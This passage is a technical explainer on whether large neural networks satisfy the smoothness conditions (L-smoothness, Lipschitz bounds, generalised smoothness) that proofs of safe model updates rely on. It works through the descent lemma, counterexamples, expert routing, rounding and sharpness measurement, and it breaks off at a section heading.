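# Do large neural networks satisfy the smoothness that safe-update guarantees assume?

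## What a safe-update guarantee promises, and how smoothness enters the proof

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Developers train a network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure, and they often keep changing them after release to add a skill or fix a fault. Any such change is an update, and an update that improves one thing can damage another. A safe-update guarantee is a theorem that if an update meets stated conditions, a chosen measure of the model will not get worse, or will stay above a set limit.

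A safe-update guarantee is appealing in practice because it could let developers skip some testing. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out that re-validating a whole model after every update is often too expensive, too slow or dependent on data that is no longer available. They define the guarantee formally. Let θ be the current parameters, and let M be an update mechanism that takes θ and any new dataset and returns a change to the parameters. A function φ scores the resulting model, and lower scores are better. M is δ-safe if, for every new dataset, the expected value of φ after the update is at most δ.

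This guarantee requires the starting model to meet the limit already, since the new dataset might be empty. A mechanism that never changes the model is safe, so safety alone is easy, and the difficulty is staying safe while the model still learns. The limit δ here is absolute, whereas other guarantees are relative and promise that the new model is no worse than the one just before it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region of parameters that provably meets the limit. Most other proofs assume smoothness, which means roughly that the measure changes gently when the parameters change gently. The proofs differ in how they define "gently" and in which measure they use.

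### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The loss f(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient ∇f(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

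θ_new = θ_old − η∇f(θ_old)

The factor η is the learning rate. The size of the step is η times the length of the gradient, ‖∇f‖, not η alone (Sutherland 2024, *Optimization*).

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measure how the slope along each parameter changes as each parameter moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If the loss f has only one parameter, the gradient is f′ and the sharpness is f″.

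### Lipschitz continuity and L-smoothness

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if one fixed number K satisfies

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K‖a − b‖ for every pair of points a and b.

The output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. A function is L-smooth if its gradient has this property:

‖∇f(a) − ∇f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for every pair a and b.

Lipschitz continuity limits the slope, and L-smoothness limits how fast the slope can change. For a function with second derivatives, Sutherland shows that L-smoothness holds exactly when every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −L and L, so the sharpness never exceeds L. (Mathematicians outside optimisation use "smooth" to mean infinitely differentiable.) Four simple functions show that neither Lipschitz continuity nor L-smoothness implies the other.

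| Function, over the whole line | Lipschitz continuous? | L-smooth? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | Yes, K = 1 | No: the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero |
| x² | No: the slope 2x grows without limit | Yes, L = 2 |
| x⁴ | No: the slope 4x³ grows without limit | No: the curvature 12x² grows without limit |
| Step (0 below zero, 1 from zero up) | No: a jump of 1 over any distance, however short | No: no gradient exists at the jump |

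On a bounded range, x⁴ is L-smooth, but L grows with the range, from 12 between −1 and 1 to 1,200 between −10 and 10. A step function is not L-smooth on any range that includes the jump. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives as the textbook loss for classification a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is a step function of the number that decides the answer. A step function also has no slope to follow, which is one reason developers train on log-probabilities and count right answers only afterwards.

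### Four relations that may or may not be smooth

Asking whether "the model" is smooth is therefore too vague, because update proofs involve at least four relations: from parameters to training loss, from parameters to output probabilities, from policy to return, and from parameters to a measured capability or safety score.

Gradient-descent theory concerns the training loss. Most operations in a network can be differentiated any number of times, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, observe that two popular components, ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers), produce losses whose gradients jump. Such a loss is not strictly L-smooth, even if the jumps are small enough to do no harm.

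The loss is calculated from the output probabilities. If those probabilities change gradually with the parameters, the loss usually does too. But −log p has slope −1/p, so when p is one in a million, a tiny change in p changes the loss a great deal.

In reinforcement learning, guarantees are most naturally stated in terms of the policy, the probabilities with which a model chooses its next action or token, rather than the model's parameters. The return is the policy's expected total reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a simple case in which a judge labels each response with a number between 0 and 1. Let κ be the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Then the average label can differ by at most √(κ/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1.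 Policy-improvement bounds extend this reasoning to long chains of actions. As the paper explains, the bound covers only the prompts and context in which κ is small. Its training runs penalised divergence under a protective system prompt, which does not limit the model's behaviour in plain chat.

People usually care about the last relation, from the parameters to a benchmark result or a rate of unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* assumes that this relation is Lipschitz near the starting model, but reports that its experiments did not estimate the constant. Smoothness then depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it draws them at random according to its probabilities, the unsafe rate is an average over those draws and varies smoothly whenever the probabilities do. If it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), the output changes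 abruptly when the top two candidates swap ranks, and the score is a step function of the parameters.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such near-ties, where the top two tokens have almost equal probability, are common in reasoning models. It also reports that greedy accuracy varies with the type and number of processors and with the batch size. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different greedy outputs from the same model and prompt just by switching between two 16-bit number formats. When they recomputed the last layer more precisely, only at near-ties, exact agreement rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one kind of processor. Rounding affects the arithmetic much as a very small update would.

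It is less clear how much this matters for a score averaged over many prompts. With 200 prompts, one flipped verdict moves the average by only 0.005, but many verdicts can flip together. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also records two greedy runs of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same harmful requests, with no change to its parameters. The unsafe rates were 3.9% and 3.0%, and 63% of the responses were identical to the byte. Any guarantee about a measured score must allow for at least that much noise.

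### Smooth in the parameters, or smooth in the input

In the large literature on robustness, "Lipschitz" describes how much a network's output can change when its input changes, such as when someone alters a few pixels of an image, while the parameters stay fixed. Update proofs instead hold the inputs fixed and change the parameters. A network can be Lipschitz in its input without being Lipschitz in its parameters. For example, suppose a network has one parameter w and outputs x when w ≥ 0 and −x when w < 0. It is Lipschitz in x with K = 1 for every w, but its output jumps as w crosses zero unless x = 0.

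In layered networks, smoothness in the weights is nevertheless closely related to smoothness in the inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. A change to an early layer's weights affects the output only by changing the input to later layers. A robustness result about the later layers can therefore form part of an update proof, but it cannot replace the proof.

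### The descent lemma

The basic safe-update guarantee is the descent lemma, which concerns one step of gradient descent on an L-smooth loss. In *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, Arora, Li and Panigrahi describe it as the basis of most convergence proofs in the field.

Write g for the gradient at the old parameters and d = −ηg for the step. Walk in a straight line from old to new, with t running from 0 to 1, so that the position at time t is θ_old + td. The total change in the loss is the slope along the walk, added up:

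f(new) − f(old) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(θ_old + td) · d dt

Now split the gradient met along the way into the gradient at the start, g, and the amount by which it has since drifted from g. The first part contributes

g · d = −η‖g‖²

This is the fall in loss one would get if the slope never changed. The drift is where smoothness comes in. At time t the walk has covered a distance t‖d‖, so L-smoothness limits the drift to Lt‖d‖. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so the drift contributes at most

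∫₀¹ Lt‖d‖² dt = (L/2)‖d‖² = (L/2)η²‖g‖²

Add the two parts together:

f(new) ≤ f(old) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖²

If η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive, and the loss must fall unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2L). For any η up to 1/L, the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses a simpler guarantee, a fall of at least (η/2)‖g‖². It also shows that the gradients must eventually become small if the loss has a lower bound, because the loss then cannot keep falling by a fixed amount.

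For example, f(x) = 10x² has gradient 20x and curvature 20 everywhere, so L = 20 and the critical learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into x − 20ηx = (1 − 20η)x. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8. Starting from x = 1, the loss goes from 10 to 6.4 to about 4.1, and after ten steps it is close to 0.1. With η = 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2. Each step still goes in the right direction, but it is too long for the curvature, so x lands further away on the other side of the minimum. The loss goes from 10 to 14.4 to 20.7, and passes 380 at the tenth step.

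The same comparison can start from the learning rate. For a given η, gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the sharpness exceeds the stability threshold, 2/η. The threshold is about 22.2 for η = 0.09 and about 18.2 for η = 0.11, so a curvature of 20 is stable at the first rate but not at the second. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.11 the iterates converge along the flat direction and diverge along the steep one. A single direction with curvature above the threshold is enough to make gradient descent diverge, and a language model has billions of directions.

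*On the Unstable Convergence Regime of Gradient Descent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues) states that η < 2/L is a sufficient condition for general L-smooth losses but is necessary for stability only on quadratics. A training run that violates this condition loses the guarantee but may still go well.

### What the lemma needs

The proof used the smoothness bound only between the old point and the new one, so it doesn't need a global constant. This helps because global constants are often far too pessimistic for neural networks, according to *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026). But the bound has to hold along the whole step, not just at its two ends. Sutherland's example is the absolute value function, starting at x = 0.1 with η = 0.3. The slope is 1, so the step lands on −0.2 and the loss doubles. The curvature is zero at both ends, but the step crosses the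 kink at x = 0. *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods* (2024) develops smoothness measures that depend only on the step taken and can be much smaller than the global L. The tighter of its two main versions is hard to compute because it depends on the loss along the whole step.

One must also know the smoothness constant before taking the step. Weissmann proves that for any differentiable loss, a short enough step against a non-zero gradient reduces the loss. This result needs no smoothness constant, but it is nearly useless as a guarantee because it doesn't specify how short the step must be. In practice, according to Arora and colleagues, people assume that some bound on the curvature exists and find a workable step size η by trial and error.

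The constant can instead be estimated, but the estimate may be too low. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, accepts an update if it lies within a distance m/L of a model already known to be safe, where m is the safety margin and L is here the Lipschitz constant of the safety measure itself. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens estimated L from 100 random probes in a space of 147,456 adjustable parameters and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. Scrivens therefore describes the result as conditional on the estimate. In that many dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/384 of the steepest slope, so a factor of five seems to give little protection against an update that happens to follow the steepest direction.

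The lemma also assumes that each step uses the exact gradient over all the data, whereas real training estimates it from a small random batch. A step based on such an estimate can raise the loss even when the learning rate is below 2/L. Suppose the data consist of two examples with losses 10(x − 1)² and 10(x + 1)². Their average is 10x² + 10, which has L = 20 as before and its minimum at x = 0. At that minimum, the gradient of the first example alone is −20, so a step with η = 0.09 moves x to 1.8 and raises the average loss from 10 to 42.4. Theorems for stochastic gradient descent exist, but they are weaker. The one Sutherland cites concerns averages over the randomness, and it concludes that the expected gradient becomes small at some point in a long run. It does not guarantee that each step leaves the model no worse.

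Finally, the loss has to measure what the developer cares about. Suppose a developer reduces a fine-tuning loss f and also cares about a safety score s, for which higher is better. To first approximation, the step changes s by −η∇s · ∇f. The sign depends on the angle between the two gradients, which the descent lemma for f does not constrain. *GradShield* (2026) uses this quantity to filter training data, treating an example as harmful if the update it causes points against the gradient of the safety score. Its theorem assumes that the safety score is differentiable in the weights, that the gradient-based update has bounded size, and that the learning rate is constant and small. Reducing f can also lower s in practice. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning a language model on maths problems breaks its safety guardrails.

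### False conditions and useless constants

A smoothness assumption can fail to give a useful guarantee in two ways, which call for different remedies. The condition may be false because no valid constant exists, as with the step function. The theorem then does not apply, though its conclusion might still hold by luck. The condition may also be true with a smallest valid constant so large that the theorem's conclusion, while correct, is too weak to rule anything out.

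A function can be Lipschitz with a constant too large to be useful. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) rises from 0 to 1 around x = 0, and its steepest slope is k/4. When k is four million, the curve looks like a step on any ordinary graph, yet it is differentiable everywhere and Lipschitz with K = 1,000,000. If x changes by 0.001, the Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by up to 1,000. The output always stays between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to rule anything out.

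Transformers, the networks behind current language models, provide examples of both. Standard self-attention, which lets a model relate the words of a text to each other, is not globally Lipschitz in its input, so the condition is false there. Newhouse and colleagues modified the architecture and limited the size of the weights to guarantee a bound on the Lipschitz constant. With a bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter model predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary baseline's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller than this upper bound, but finding a network's exact constant is computationally hard.

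A smoothness condition that fails over the full range often holds on a restricted one, with a large constant, as with x⁴. Sutherland works through a small network with an input layer W, ReLU units and output weights v. The curvature of its squared error with respect to v grows with the square of W, so multiplying W by 10 multiplies that curvature by 100. No single L therefore works for all possible weights. If W stays within limits, an L exists, but wider limits require a larger L. The proof must then also show that training stays within those limits.

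### How per-step bounds add up

Training takes many steps, so a bound on one step is rarely enough. Relative guarantees of the descent-lemma type extend to the whole run without weakening, because if no single step can make the measure worse, a hundred thousand steps cannot either.

Bounds on the size of a change are much less useful over many steps. Suppose each step may change a safety score by at most 0.0001. Over 100,000 steps, the permitted total is 10. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the bound is already vacuous after 10,000 steps. To keep the total within 0.01, each step could change the score by at most one ten-millionth. Actual drift is probably smaller than the worst case. If the changes were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, the typical total would be about 0.03. But successive updates are not independent, because they optimize the same objective, and a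 guarantee must cover the case where they all change the score in the same direction.

The sum must be kept from growing, and the safety-restoration method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* does this by pulling the weights back towards the released model at every update. Let Γ be a limit on the length of the update direction. Γ is another quantity that the experiments did not measure. With that paper's settings, the bound on the total distance travelled without the pull grows by 0.0005Γ per step, reaching 50Γ after 100,000 steps. With the pull, the distance can never exceed 0.1Γ, however long training lasts. Keeping the weights this close to the released model also limits how much they can improve. An absolute limit, as in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition, avoids the accumulation by holding every new model to the same fixed standard instead of its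 predecessor's.

Error probabilities also accumulate. If a checking procedure wrongly accepts one unsafe update in a thousand, it has a more than 99% chance of accepting at least one of 5,000 independent unsafe proposals. Scrivens therefore requires the error rates of successive checks to have a finite sum, even over an endless series of updates. A constant positive error rate, however small, cannot meet that requirement. The rate must be zero or shrink fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² at the nth update.

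## Whether one smoothness bound can hold for a whole network

The descent lemma needs a constant L that limits the curvature wherever a step might go. As Sutherland's small ReLU network showed, no single L covers every setting of the weights once layers multiply each other. An even simpler network, with two layers and one weight in each, shows how widely the curvature can vary. The first layer multiplies the input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. If the correct output for an input of 1 is also 1, the loss is

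f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The slope along a is b(ab − 1), and the slope along b is a(ab − 1). The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal.

The loss reaches its minimum, zero, wherever ab = 1. At these points the Hessian's off-diagonal entries equal 1 and its determinant, a²b² − 1, is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). These three networks compute the same function, yet their sharpness differs by a factor of up to about 5,000, and it grows without limit as a increases along the curve ab = 1.

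The difference affects even a single gradient step. At (1, 1.1), the output is 1.1 and the loss is 0.005. A step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.989, 1.09) and cuts the loss to about 0.003. The point (10, 0.11) has the same output and loss, but a step with the same learning rate reduces b from 0.11 to 0.01. The output drops to 0.1, and the loss rises to 0.405, which is 81 times its old value.

Limiting the weights restores a finite L, but a loose one. If a and b both stay between −R and R, the smallest valid L is 3R² + 1. For R = 10 that is 301, so the lemma covers only learning rates below about 0.0066, although a rate a hundred times larger would also work near (1, 1). Considering only parameters whose loss is no higher than the current loss doesn't give a finite L, because the loss is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, where a or b can be arbitrarily large.

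Depth makes the problem worse. With three one-weight layers, the sharpness at a minimum is 1/a² + 1/b² + 1/c², which exceeds 10,000 at (10, 10, 0.01) even though no weight is larger than 10. Practical networks can also be rescaled without changing their outputs, for example by multiplying the weights that feed a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights that leave it by 10. Normalisation layers rescale a layer's values to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before one by c leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature in those weights by c². The curvature therefore rises steeply as the weights shrink towards zero, until the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero limits it.

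### Letting the bound grow with the gradient

If no fixed L works, perhaps the bound can vary with the parameters. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, proposed a bound that depends on the gradient:

‖∇²f‖ ≤ L0 + L1‖∇f‖

The left-hand side is the largest curvature in absolute value. A function is (L0, L1)-smooth if it satisfies the inequality everywhere for some fixed L0 and L1. No single L bounds the curvature of x⁴ everywhere, but x⁴ is (L0, L1)-smooth on the whole line with L0 = 12 and L1 = 3, because its slope grows faster than its curvature.

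The idea came from measurements on a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that preceded transformers, on a standard collection of English text. They estimated the local smoothness constant during training and found that it rose and fell with the length of the gradient. This fits a common practice in language modelling called gradient clipping, which shortens the update whenever the gradient is too long. Their proof contains a replacement for the descent lemma. If the step is no longer than 1 or 1/L1, and the learning rate is at most

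1/(5L0 + 4L1‖∇f‖)

then the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖². The permitted learning rate shrinks where the gradient is long, much as it does under clipping. This would be a practical safe-update guarantee if networks satisfied the condition.

Multi-layer networks do not satisfy (L0, L1)-smoothness globally. The gradient is zero at every minimum of f(a, b), so the condition would require a² + b² ≤ L0 there, but a² + b² can be arbitrarily large at these minima. Cooper (2024), in *A Theoretical Study of the (L0,L1)-Smoothness Condition in Deep Learning*, proved that the condition fails for feedforward networks with at least two layers, under either squared-error or cross-entropy loss. Cooper's *An empirical study of the (L0, L1)-smoothness condition* reports experiments that support the same conclusion.

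*Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (Patel and Varner, 2024) shows that the condition still fails when ‖∇f‖ is replaced with ‖∇f‖^ρ, for every ρ. Its simplest example is a chain of four one-weight layers with the classification loss log(1 + e^(−wxyz)), where w, x, y and z are the weights. At the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n log n), the gradient has length of about log n, while the curvature is at least about n(log n)². Increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles the gradient's length from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the lower limit on the curvature from about 48,000 to about 190 million.

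Patel and Varner extend the result to linear networks of any width with four or more layers. Of the conditions they compare, these networks satisfy only a local one, under which every point has some neighbourhood with its own constant. This condition is too weak to support a guarantee because it specifies neither the size of the neighbourhood nor the constant. They cite specially constructed functions that meet the local condition and on which many standard optimisers diverge. They recommend that researchers check whether their networks satisfy a smoothness condition before assuming it. Researchers still publish proofs that assume (L0, L1)-smoothness, including a convergence result for stochastic gradient descent in *Taming stochastic gradient descent* (Apidopoulos, Lytras and Mertikopoulos, 2026).

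### Letting the bound grow with the loss

The bound could instead depend on the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum f*. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, study this condition:

‖∇²f‖ ≤ H0 + H1(f − f*)

The bound based on the loss is meant to explain warm-up, the practice of starting training with a small learning rate and raising it. The loss falls during early training, so this bound allows the learning rate to rise. The gradient sometimes grows during the same period, so a bound based on it would require a falling learning rate just when practitioners raise it.

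The excess-loss condition is weaker than (L0, L1)-smoothness, since every (L0, L1)-smooth function with a lower bound also satisfies it. But f(a, b) still violates it, because the excess loss is zero at every minimum, so a² + b² would have to stay below H0 at all of them.

Alimisis and colleagues therefore add assumptions about the weights. One is balance, which in its simplest form means that all layers have weights of the same overall size. For f(a, b), balance means |a| = |b|. That leaves only the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both with sharpness 2, so the condition holds with H0 = 3.5 and H1 = 3. Assuming balance, they prove theorems for linear networks and, with further conditions, for networks with one layer of leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. For networks with more such layers, they must raise the excess loss to a power that depends on the depth.

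Assuming balanced weights is partly justified. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start balanced stay balanced. But it also preserves any initial imbalance, and a developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts with whatever imbalance that model has.

The other assumption is an L2 penalty, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Because large weights then raise the loss, a low total loss implies limited weights. The condition then holds for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, but H1 contains terms proportional to 1/λ. With λ = 0.0001, the formula for classification multiplies the squared size of the dataset by a number on the order of 20,000, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. (L0, L1)-smoothness can still fail with the penalty. Alimisis and colleagues give a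 penalised two-layer network in which the curvature grows with the square of one weight while the gradient grows only in proportion to that weight.

They also measured language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, trained at a small constant learning rate. After a brief initial phase, the estimated smoothness constant fell roughly linearly with the loss during early training. They acknowledge that the bound gets worse after the warm-up phase, so even as an approximation it applies to only part of a training run.

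### Bounds that hold only where training goes

All these counterexamples rule out a bound over the whole parameter space, but a proof uses the bound only between successive points on the training path, which may never go near (100, 0.01). A guarantee that relies on this needs an argument, available before training starts, that the path will stay in a region where the bound holds.

Such an argument exists for f(a, b). One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the imbalance cannot grow unless the steps are very large. If the loss doesn't rise, ab stays at least as close to 1 as it was at the start. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², these two facts limit a² + b² and therefore the curvature. If training starts at (1, 1.1), the curvature can never exceed 2.31, and any learning rate up to 0.86 lowers the loss at every step until the gradient vanishes.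 If it starts at (10, 0.11), the limit is about 100.1, so the learning rate must stay just below 0.02.

In *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to mirror descent, a family of methods that generalises gradient descent to other ways of measuring distance. They prove by induction that the excess loss never rises above its starting value, which keeps the gradient, and therefore the curvature, below a fixed limit. However, they assume their curvature condition holds throughout the domain, and most of their theorems require a convex loss (one with no separate valleys or humps). Multi-layer networks do not have convex losses, and even f(a, b) has two separate curves of minima.

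For language models, researchers have instead measured smoothness along the path that training takes. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, give each layer its own L0 and L1. The change in a layer's gradient must be at most (L0 + L1 × the size of that gradient) × the distance the layer moved. This inequality fails for some pairs of parameter settings of f(a, b), because moving b alone changes the slope along a even though a has moved no distance. But Riabinin and colleagues note that their proofs need it to hold only between consecutive steps of training.

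Riabinin and colleagues tested the bound by training NanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps on web text. At each step they divided the change in each layer's gradient by the distance the layer had moved. They then fitted L0 and L1 to these measurements, and the fitted curves followed them closely. L0 was close to zero in every layer. L1 was about 70 for weight matrices in the transformer blocks and about 1.3 for the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. When L0 is zero, the step length recommended in the theory is 1/L1, which gives 0.014 for the blocks and 0.77 for the embedding. The run used 0.018 and 1.08, which other researchers had already found by trial and error. Yu and colleagues repeated the fits on GPT-2 models and also found close agreement.

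The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The optimiser moves each layer by a preset length, so the measured smoothness is the change in the gradient divided by that length, which is 0.018 for the blocks and 1.08 for the embedding. The team computed successive gradients on different batches of text. If these gradients are mostly batch noise, they are almost unrelated, and the difference between two unrelated vectors of equal length is about √2 times as long as either one. The fitted L1 would then be roughly √2/0.018 = 79 for the blocks and √2/1.08 = 1.31 for the embedding, whatever the shape of the loss. The actual fits were 70 and 1.3, so the recommended step lengths may largely reflect the step lengths already in use.

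Computing each gradient on the whole dataset removes the noise. Both teams did this for small image networks, and the fits remained good. Yu and colleagues say the same check is computationally infeasible for language models. Even without noise, a gradient cannot change by more than the sum of its sizes before and after the step. If those sizes are similar, an L1 of about 2 divided by the step length will always fit.

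A good fit also does not provide a bound in advance. Riabinin and colleagues fitted their curve to the whole run by minimising squared error with an extra penalty for underestimates, so some measurements can still lie above it. Each measurement covers only the direction in which the model moved. A different learning rate could take training through a different region, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens. In their language model, the link between gradient and smoothness was strong with clipping and a learning rate of 30, but much weaker without clipping at a learning rate of 2. An image network showed no link under default training, but one appeared with clipping and a large learning rate. Their explanation is that clipping lets training cross rougher regions without diverging. A better test would fix the constants after one run and count how often the next run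 exceeds the resulting bound.

### Kinks, switches and rounding

Some common components cause more basic trouble, because the gradient or even the output jumps.

ReLU units are the mildest case. The loss ½(ReLU(w) − 1)² has slope 0 when w is negative and slope w − 1 when w is positive. The loss is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to −1 at w = 0, so no smoothness bound L holds on any range that includes zero. In a large network, the kinks from different training examples fall at different parameter values, and averaging over N examples divides each jump by N. The average gradient then changes in many tiny jumps, which can look like ordinary curvature at the scale of a training step. Many recent language models avoid kinks by using smooth activation functions.

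Expert routing is a more serious problem for a single smoothness bound. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer uses only the k experts with the highest scores. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and k = 1. For some token, A has score w, which is a parameter, and outputs 4, while B has score 0.5 and outputs −4. The layer converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then multiplies the chosen expert's output by its weight, which is about ½ when the scores are nearly equal. A logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the layer's output z into the probability of the correct next token.

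At w = 0.5001, A wins. The layer outputs about 2, the correct token has probability 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. At w = 0.4999, B wins. The layer outputs about −2, the probability is 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. Changing one parameter by 0.0002 raises the loss by 2, whereas the gradient at w = 0.5001 predicts a rise of about 0.00002. As with the step function, no Lipschitz constant exists.

Using more experts per token shrinks the jump in output when the selected experts change, but doesn't remove it. When two experts swap places at the cutoff, both have the same non-zero weight, and the output jumps by that weight times the difference between their outputs. Averaging over many tokens smooths the loss, as it does with ReLU kinks, but the full jump remains for an individual prompt. The computed gradient treats the choice of experts as fixed, so it omits any contribution from switches to the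 slope of the average loss. Switches also cause problems in reinforcement learning.

Rounding produces smaller jumps. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only at intervals of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If a weight of 1 receives an update of 0.003, it rounds back to 1 and the update disappears. An update of 0.004 moves it by 0.0078. Developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights and round it only for the main calculations, so the computed loss changes in steps as the precise copy changes. If the unrounded loss is Lipschitz with constant K, and rounding moves the parameters by at most δ, then the rounded loss satisfies

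|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K(‖a − b‖ + 2δ)

A proof can treat 2Kδ as a fixed extra error. This error is larger when a developer compresses a model to 4 bits per weight for release, so a guarantee for the original weights does not automatically cover the compressed model. The inequality also does not apply when rounding changes which expert the model uses, because the unrounded loss is then not Lipschitz.

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so, like routing, it can switch abruptly when the scores change slightly. The alternative is to divide the scores by a temperature T, convert them to probabilities and sample. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by s, the chance of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). The steepest slope of this curve is 1/(4T), which is 0.25 at T = 1 and 25 at T = 0.01. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding and the steepest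 slope grows without limit. One changed token also alters the context for every later token, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

Sampling removes the jump, but the guarantee gets weaker as answers get longer. Suppose an update changes the probability of any event at each token by at most 0.001. Over a 1,000-token answer, these limits add up to 1, so the guarantee is only that the probability of an unsafe answer changes by at most 1, which is true of any update.

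### Transformers designed to satisfy a bound

Designers can also build a bound into the network, as Newhouse and colleagues did for transformers, though their bound applies to changes in the inputs, not in the parameters. They were able to train their models without layer normalisation and several other common stabilising measures. They got the same performance with a lower bound when they replaced AdamW, a standard optimiser, with Muon, whose updates all have the same spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector).

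A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare text. Internet text is harder to predict, and a transformer reached ordinary accuracy on it only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

An input bound of this kind can help limit the effect of a parameter update. Suppose an update adds a matrix ΔW to one layer's weights, the input to that layer has length at most h, and the later layers together have Lipschitz constant K. Then the network's output changes by at most K × h × ‖ΔW‖. With K = 10, h = 1 and ‖ΔW‖ = 0.001, the limit is 0.01, which is a useful guarantee. With K = 10²⁶⁴, the limit would be about 10²¹⁹ even if ‖ΔW‖ were about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

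Even the useful version only limits how far the output can move. It does not limit the curvature, so it does not guarantee that the loss will fall.

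## How curvature behaves under plain gradient descent

Even if no useful bound covers the whole parameter space, training might stay in regions where the curvature is low enough for the learning rate, η. Researchers can check this by measuring the sharpness during training and comparing it with the stability threshold, 2/η. Full-batch gradient descent gives the clearest test because every step uses the exact gradient over all the training data, so batch noise cannot explain a rise in the loss.

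### How researchers measure sharpness

The Hessian of a model with 124 million parameters has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Researchers instead compute its product with one vector at a time. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v:

Hv ≈ (∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)) / ε, for a small ε

Software computes the exact limit by differentiating the single number ∇f · v. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), this takes roughly twice the computation of a backward pass, which produces an ordinary gradient.

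Power iteration then finds the largest eigenvalue. *PyHessian* (2019) describes starting with a random vector scaled to length 1, then repeatedly multiplying it by the Hessian and rescaling the result. Each multiplication stretches the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. With curvatures of 20 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (20, 1), then (400, 1), then (8,000, 1), ignoring the rescaling. By then each multiplication lengthens the vector by a factor very close to 20, the sharpness.

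A random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the steepest direction, so the first estimate takes many rounds. Later estimates need fewer because the steepest direction changes slowly. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that one to three rounds are generally enough. The method finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so in rare cases it returns a negative one. If it stops too early, it underestimates. It also measures curvature at a single point, whereas the descent lemma needs a bound along the whole next step.

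### Sharpness rises to the stability threshold

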